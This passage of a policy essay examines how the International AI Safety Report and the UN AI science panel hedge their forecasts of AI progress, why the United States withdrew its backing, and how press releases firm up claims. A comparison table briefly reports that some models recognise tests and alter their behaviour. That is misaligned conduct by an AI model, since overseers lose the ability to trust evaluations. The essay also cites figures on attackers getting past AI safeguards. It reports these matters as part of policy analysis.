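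Bengio published the interim report in May 2024, a month after progress began to speed up in Epoch's data. Nobody could have known this then, because one month of data can't establish a new trend. The experts who expected a slowdown were wrong about the next two years on these measures, but the report's hedge was reasonable at the time.

The numerical forecasts also turned out too low in mathematics. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the leading score at 88% in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel's figure covers three tiers of the test, presumably including problems above undergraduate level, which would make the underestimate larger. One early result proves little about a median forecast, since outcomes should exceed it half the time.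 But the panel also notes that AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted".

AI progress had not accelerated dramatically by the pilot study's definition either. At 15.3 points a year, two years of progress on Epoch's index equal nearly four years at the earlier pace of 8.1, fewer than the six that the forecasters had in mind. This is only a rough check, because the panel's chart starts in 2022 and the forecasters may have been thinking of a different measure.

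None of these measurements shows how useful AI is in ordinary work. METR's tasks leave out "messy" features such as incomplete information, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. Success also falls quickly as tasks get longer. Models that completed half of the 2.5-hour tasks completed fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones. The measure should become less reliable as AI improves, because the set of 170 tasks includes a limited number of long ones. An index of benchmarks has similar problems, since models may have memorised some answers and near-perfect scores can't distinguish a very good model from a better one.

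A sceptic from 2024 could still argue that reliability has improved more slowly than test scores. This may be true, but the 2024 summary did not distinguish between the two. If Bengio had written that some experts expected a slowdown "in reliability at long tasks", readers in 2026 could check whether those experts were right.

### Surviving hedges and accurate ones

Like the interim report, the 2026 edition includes the possibility that AI progress will be slow. Writers may keep a hedge like this because the evidence still supports it, because nobody wants to argue about removing it, or because it is too vague for any result to contradict. Its presence in both reports doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

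"Anything from slow to extremely rapid" is the clearest example of the third kind. Almost any future would fit the phrase, so it is nearly impossible to refute, but it hardly helps planners. The 2024 sentence about two camps is also hard to refute, because it describes what experts believed. That description was presumably accurate even though one camp was mistaken about AI.

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to judge. A common method is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so that lower is better. Suppose three forecasters give these chances for the outcomes in the 2026 summary, and progress then continues at current rates:

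| Forecaster | Slows or plateaus | Continues | Accelerates | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.24 |
| B | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| C | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 |

C did worse than B, who claimed to know nothing. The published sentence can't be scored, because "plausible" fits all three rows. If the writers asked the same experts for probabilities each year and printed them, readers could learn whose probabilities to trust. One outcome would not be enough, since a good forecaster can be unlucky, but the reports contain dozens of claims that could be scored this way.

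By this standard, the 2026 report's hedge about a slowdown is still reasonable. More than three years remain before 2030, and energy, data or investment could run short in that time. The recent acceleration makes a slowdown less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues should have been more careful with the seven-month doubling time, because their own earlier publication gave them reason to print a range.

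The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the newer measurements and went too far in the other direction. Its executive summary does not mention that progress might slow or that experts disagree about the pace. The section on AI's future describes the field as advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", with no "may" or "could". The panel describes shortages of energy and high-quality data only as hampering steady progress, and it does not include a plateau among its possible futures.

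The evidence supports the panel's statement that improvement "has not slowed down", but it does not justify leaving out the possibility of a future slowdown. Five months earlier, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, had signed off on describing a slowdown as plausible. The 40 members agreed on the text among themselves in a few weeks, and they may have left the possibility out for lack of space. A finance minister who read only the UN summary would have no reason to ask what happens to a budget that relies on AI-driven growth if progress levels off in 2028.

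## Whether the wish for government backing shapes the text

No government can veto either of the AI reports, but their writers want governments to read and use them. Writers who hope for a government's support might adjust the wording without being asked. The best available test of this is the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the United States declined to support.

### The American refusal

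When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It had supported the previous edition. The US Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, and no American statement about the report appears to be public.

Governments are not asked for a signature under the published rules, so "sign" probably meant agreeing to appear on the list of countries behind the report. In July 2025 the list of people advising Bengio still included Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues named 29 countries, and the United States was the only one of the earlier 30 missing.

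The US government may have disliked the content, or may have been leaving international bodies in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. It had turned away from "AI safety" before that. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

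The American support for the 2025 edition also came from a different administration. The writers finished that text in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The change of government therefore explains the change in the American position at least as well as anything in the 2026 text does.

The closest thing to an official reason came at the summit in New Delhi, two and a half weeks after publication. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He also criticised policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks". He was talking about governance and policy in general, and Mint's account does not mention the report, which makes no rules. But if this was the objection, changing "likely" to "may" would not have met it, because the whole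 report is about risks at the frontier of AI.

### A vote before there was a text

The vote on the UN panel, about a week before Kratsios spoke, is better evidence of a general retreat. The General Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

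The American representative explained the vote in terms of sovereignty. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

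The UN panel had not yet met, so she cannot have been objecting to its wording. This makes it more plausible that the United States would have declined to back Bengio's report whatever it contained. It doesn't prove this, because a government could oppose the panel's permanent mandate from 193 states and still judge Bengio's report on its merits.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Ukrainian delegate supported the panel but abstained because he had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. This objection, too, came before the panel had published anything.

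Under a simple majority, the appointments would have failed only if 58 of the 117 supporters had voted against them. The panel's members therefore have little reason to fear that one offended government could end their work. They may still want American goodwill, because the leading US companies hold much of the data about AI systems that outsiders lack.

### What the drafts would show

Suppose the final report contained the sentence "AI systems may help novices build biological weapons", and the United States then declined to support it. At least three histories could lie behind that one sentence:

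- The draft had "will probably help". American officials asked for "may", the writers agreed in the hope of keeping them, and Washington left anyway.
- The draft already had "may". American officials asked the writers to delete the sentence, and the writers refused.
- American officials corrected a date elsewhere in the chapter. Then somebody senior decided to stay out of the report altogether.

In the first history, the wish for backing changed the text, but the backing did not come. In the second, the writers resisted, and in the third, the wording was irrelevant. The refusal fits all three equally well, though admirers of the report will be tempted to assume the second. An outsider would need the drafts and the American comments to choose between the three histories, and neither appears to be public.

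The writers were willing to publish without the backing of the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. They also kept the word "safety" in the title after NIST had dropped it and after the summit series had changed its name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", a change Kratsios welcomed. If they had been determined to please the US government, they would probably have removed that word first.

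The change of scope is harder to dismiss. In New Delhi, Kratsios gave "climate or equity" as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The 2026 edition had left out four topics, including environmental impacts and bias. His speech came too late to influence that choice, but NIST removed "AI fairness" from its list in March 2025, while Bengio and his advisers were planning the edition. They may have dropped these topics partly to keep the United States involved. No document suggests this motive, and they had other reasons to narrow the report. If this was a concession, it did not keep the United States involved, nor did it make any remaining sentence softer or firmer.

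### From "nominated by governments" to "backed by"

The official descriptions of the Expert Advisory Panel changed over the same period:

| Text | How it describes the panel | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, January 2025 | "Nominated by the governments" of the listed countries | 30 |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | "Provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach | 30 |
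| Full report, February 2026 | The same limits, with nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations" | 29 |
| Press release, February 2026 | The report is "backed by" the panel | No separate count |

The limits on the panel's role seem to have first appeared in October 2025, when Bengio published the first Key Update. He gave no reason for adding them. They would reassure a government that wanted to stay involved without seeming to favour regulation, and by then the United States was an obvious example. They would be just as useful to any official whose country was still deciding what to do about AI.

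The change in the number of countries was less visible. The 2026 panel had 32 nominating bodies, made up of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, so "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct. Repeating the previous autumn's wording would have shown that the number of countries had fallen from 30 to 29. Bengio's website gives the figure as 29, so nobody concealed the change, but readers of the report have to count the names to notice it.

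This is the clearest sign in the published record that the wish for government backing shapes official wording. But it concerns only the description of the report's supporters, and an organisation can be generous in that description while being strict about the evidence for its claims about AI.

### What a disclaimer is worth

The disclaimer makes it easier for governments to take part. A ministry can nominate an expert, read the drafts early and send comments without committing itself to any finding, because the report does not necessarily represent the ministry's views.

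Because governments are free to disown the report's text, they should also put less pressure on its wording, at least if they mainly worry about being bound by it. An IPCC delegate has to consider how each approved sentence will sound in the next treaty negotiation. Bengio's panel members have less reason to argue at length over individual words.

But a disclaimer only clarifies whose views a report expresses, and some governments will care more about who reads it. The November 2025 Key Update, a UK government publication by Bengio's team, states that sophisticated attackers can get past AI safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A government whose companies built those safeguards can say it never agreed to the figure, but the companies' customers will still read it. That government therefore has nearly as much reason to ask for softer wording as it would without the disclaimer.

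The press release then partly undercuts the disclaimer. A government that was promised a purely technical role, but finds its nominee presented as a backer, may stay away next time or ask for more changes to a text the public now associates with it.

Disclaimers also have little effect on a government that objects to the whole exercise. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) presents its information "without prejudice to the position of any State Member" and adds that it does not affect any state's position on multilateral agreements. The United States still objects, even though these terms ask states to commit to very little.

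### The EU, China and India

Other governments have said more about the reports, though mostly about who should write them and on what subjects. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and a group of other countries, told the General Assembly that the panel's excellence and independence were essential to its legitimacy. A senior European Commission official similarly asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A government that has publicly praised independence would be embarrassed to be caught asking for a convenient hedge, but nobody would catch it unless its comments on the text were published.

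China voted for the panel and asked it to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, a "core issue". This puts pressure on which topics the panel covers, but the panel could satisfy the request by adding a chapter, without changing any existing probability. China appears to have published no official position on the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, but the state-owned newspaper China Daily covered it favourably, stressing that the report had highlighted China's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

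If the wish for backing affects the text, favourable mentions are one likely result. The writers can add an accurate sentence about a country's framework without changing any finding, and the country gets something to show at home. The risk is that once several frameworks appear side by side, a sentence stating that one of them has achieved little would offend somebody. There is no evidence that China asked for the mention, and a survey of AI governance would be poor without China.

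India's support is the most visible, because its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. The Chair's office also reissued its press release two days after the launch to add a quotation from him. In the foreword he calls fair access to computing power and data "essential", and says gaps in risk management must be addressed "alongside innovation". He also describes the edition as reviewing the "concentration of power", although its contents list has no section on the subject.

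The forewords may protect the chapters by giving ministers a separate place to say what they like. In 2025, a French and a British minister wrote in their joint foreword that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". Ministers who can say this under their own names have less need to work it into the scientists' chapters. However, a hurried reader may mistake the ministers' summary for the scientists'.

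The United Kingdom made the only government statement that dealt directly with disputed wording. After the vote, its delegate urged the UN panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and "manage differences of opinion", and to publish the procedures. This was a good request, and the UK could usefully make it of the secretariat it hosts for Bengio's report, since no updated rules for that report appear to be public.

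### Publishing in time for a summit

All three main editions of Bengio's report came out shortly before an international AI summit, and the UN panel released its first report days before the Geneva dialogue, as Xinhua noted. Officials are most likely to read a report just before a meeting where they have to discuss it. A fixed date also affects who can win an argument about wording. At the IPCC, a delegation can use the end of a meeting as leverage because the text needs its consent. Where a Chair has the final say, the deadline works against reviewers, because the Chair can decline late comments.

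The most predictable effect of seeking government backing is that the text becomes out of date, because the field moves fast. OpenAI's o3 results arrived after the contributors had finished writing the 2025 edition, so its claims about AI capabilities were more cautious than the newest evidence justified, and Bengio had to correct for this in a late note.

Publicity pushes the other way. The October 2025 Key Update had no summit to serve, so it offers a rough comparison with the texts that Bengio's team and office prepared for New Delhi:

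| Subject | Key Update, October 2025 | List of key developments, February 2026 | Press release, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | A 50% success rate on some tasks of over two hours | AI agents "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour | AI systems can "autonomously complete" some tasks of "multiple hours" |
| Models that recognise tests | "A small number of studies", mostly in laboratories | "More common" for models to tell tests from real use | "Some models" can do so and can alter their behaviour |

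The press release describes AI's programming ability less carefully than the report does. In it, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report used the longer task length and left out the success rate. A manager who reads only that AI can do a three-hour job will plan differently from one who also knows that it fails about half the time.

The second row is less clear. Both February texts omit the remark about laboratories, but this may have had nothing to do with the summit. Researchers had published more by then, and a one-paragraph summary has little room for caveats. A better test would compare the hedges in both Key Updates with those in the full report's chapters on the same subjects, excluding any claim for which the later text cites a newer study.

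The press release is therefore the best evidence that publishing for ministers makes claims firmer. Bengio and colleagues describe a review process for drafts of the report but do not mention one for the publicity. One chapter lead could check the press release against the text in about an hour.

### The effect of avoiding recommendations

Neither edition of the full report recommends specific policies. This makes the report easier to support, because a government that opposes regulation can endorse a description of risks without endorsing a law. It could also soften the report's claims if writers avoid findings that sound like advice. In their list of key developments for 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management remains voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. They do not say which approach works better. The evidence may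 be too thin for a comparison, or they may have wanted to avoid the subject, and the text alone cannot show which.

The wish for government backing could also make claims firmer, because writers may present advice they cannot give openly as a finding. The November Key Update describes "defence-in-depth", the practice of using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It says in its body text that if one safeguard fails, the others "may still succeed", but its highlights state without qualification that combining safeguards "strengthens overall protection".

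How much layering safeguards strengthens protection depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If an attack that beats the first always beats the other two, one in ten gets through, and the second and third add nothing. In his foreword to the same update, Bengio admits that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain. The update could have openly recommended that developers layer their safeguards because doing so is likely to help, while stating that nobody knows by how much.

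The firmer wording of the highlight may only result from shortening a paragraph. But readers with a policy to promote, including governments, treat such descriptions as approval, even though the report is barred from making recommendations. Vaishnaw wrote that the report "highlights practical approaches", including "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take specified precautions if its model reaches a certain capability. China Daily used the same verb about China's framework.

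### Will the United States return?

As of early October 2026, no date, host or list of nominees for a third edition appears to be public, and the United States does not appear to have announced whether it will take part. Although its representative criticised the Global Dialogue in February, it did send a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue's July meeting in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to Brookings.

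Other rich countries may have been moving in a similar direction. Lawfare describes the G7 as having scaled back its concern with AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity. If that is right, the next edition's writers will be seeking support from governments that are generally less receptive to a report about risk, and they could be more tempted to soften it even if the United States stays away.

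Readers could more easily judge whether the wish for government backing shapes the text if the next edition named any government that commented on a draft but did not want to appear in the final list, and said how many of its comments the writers accepted. The 2026 edition gave no sign that the United States had commented, and readers learned of it from an interview with Bengio.
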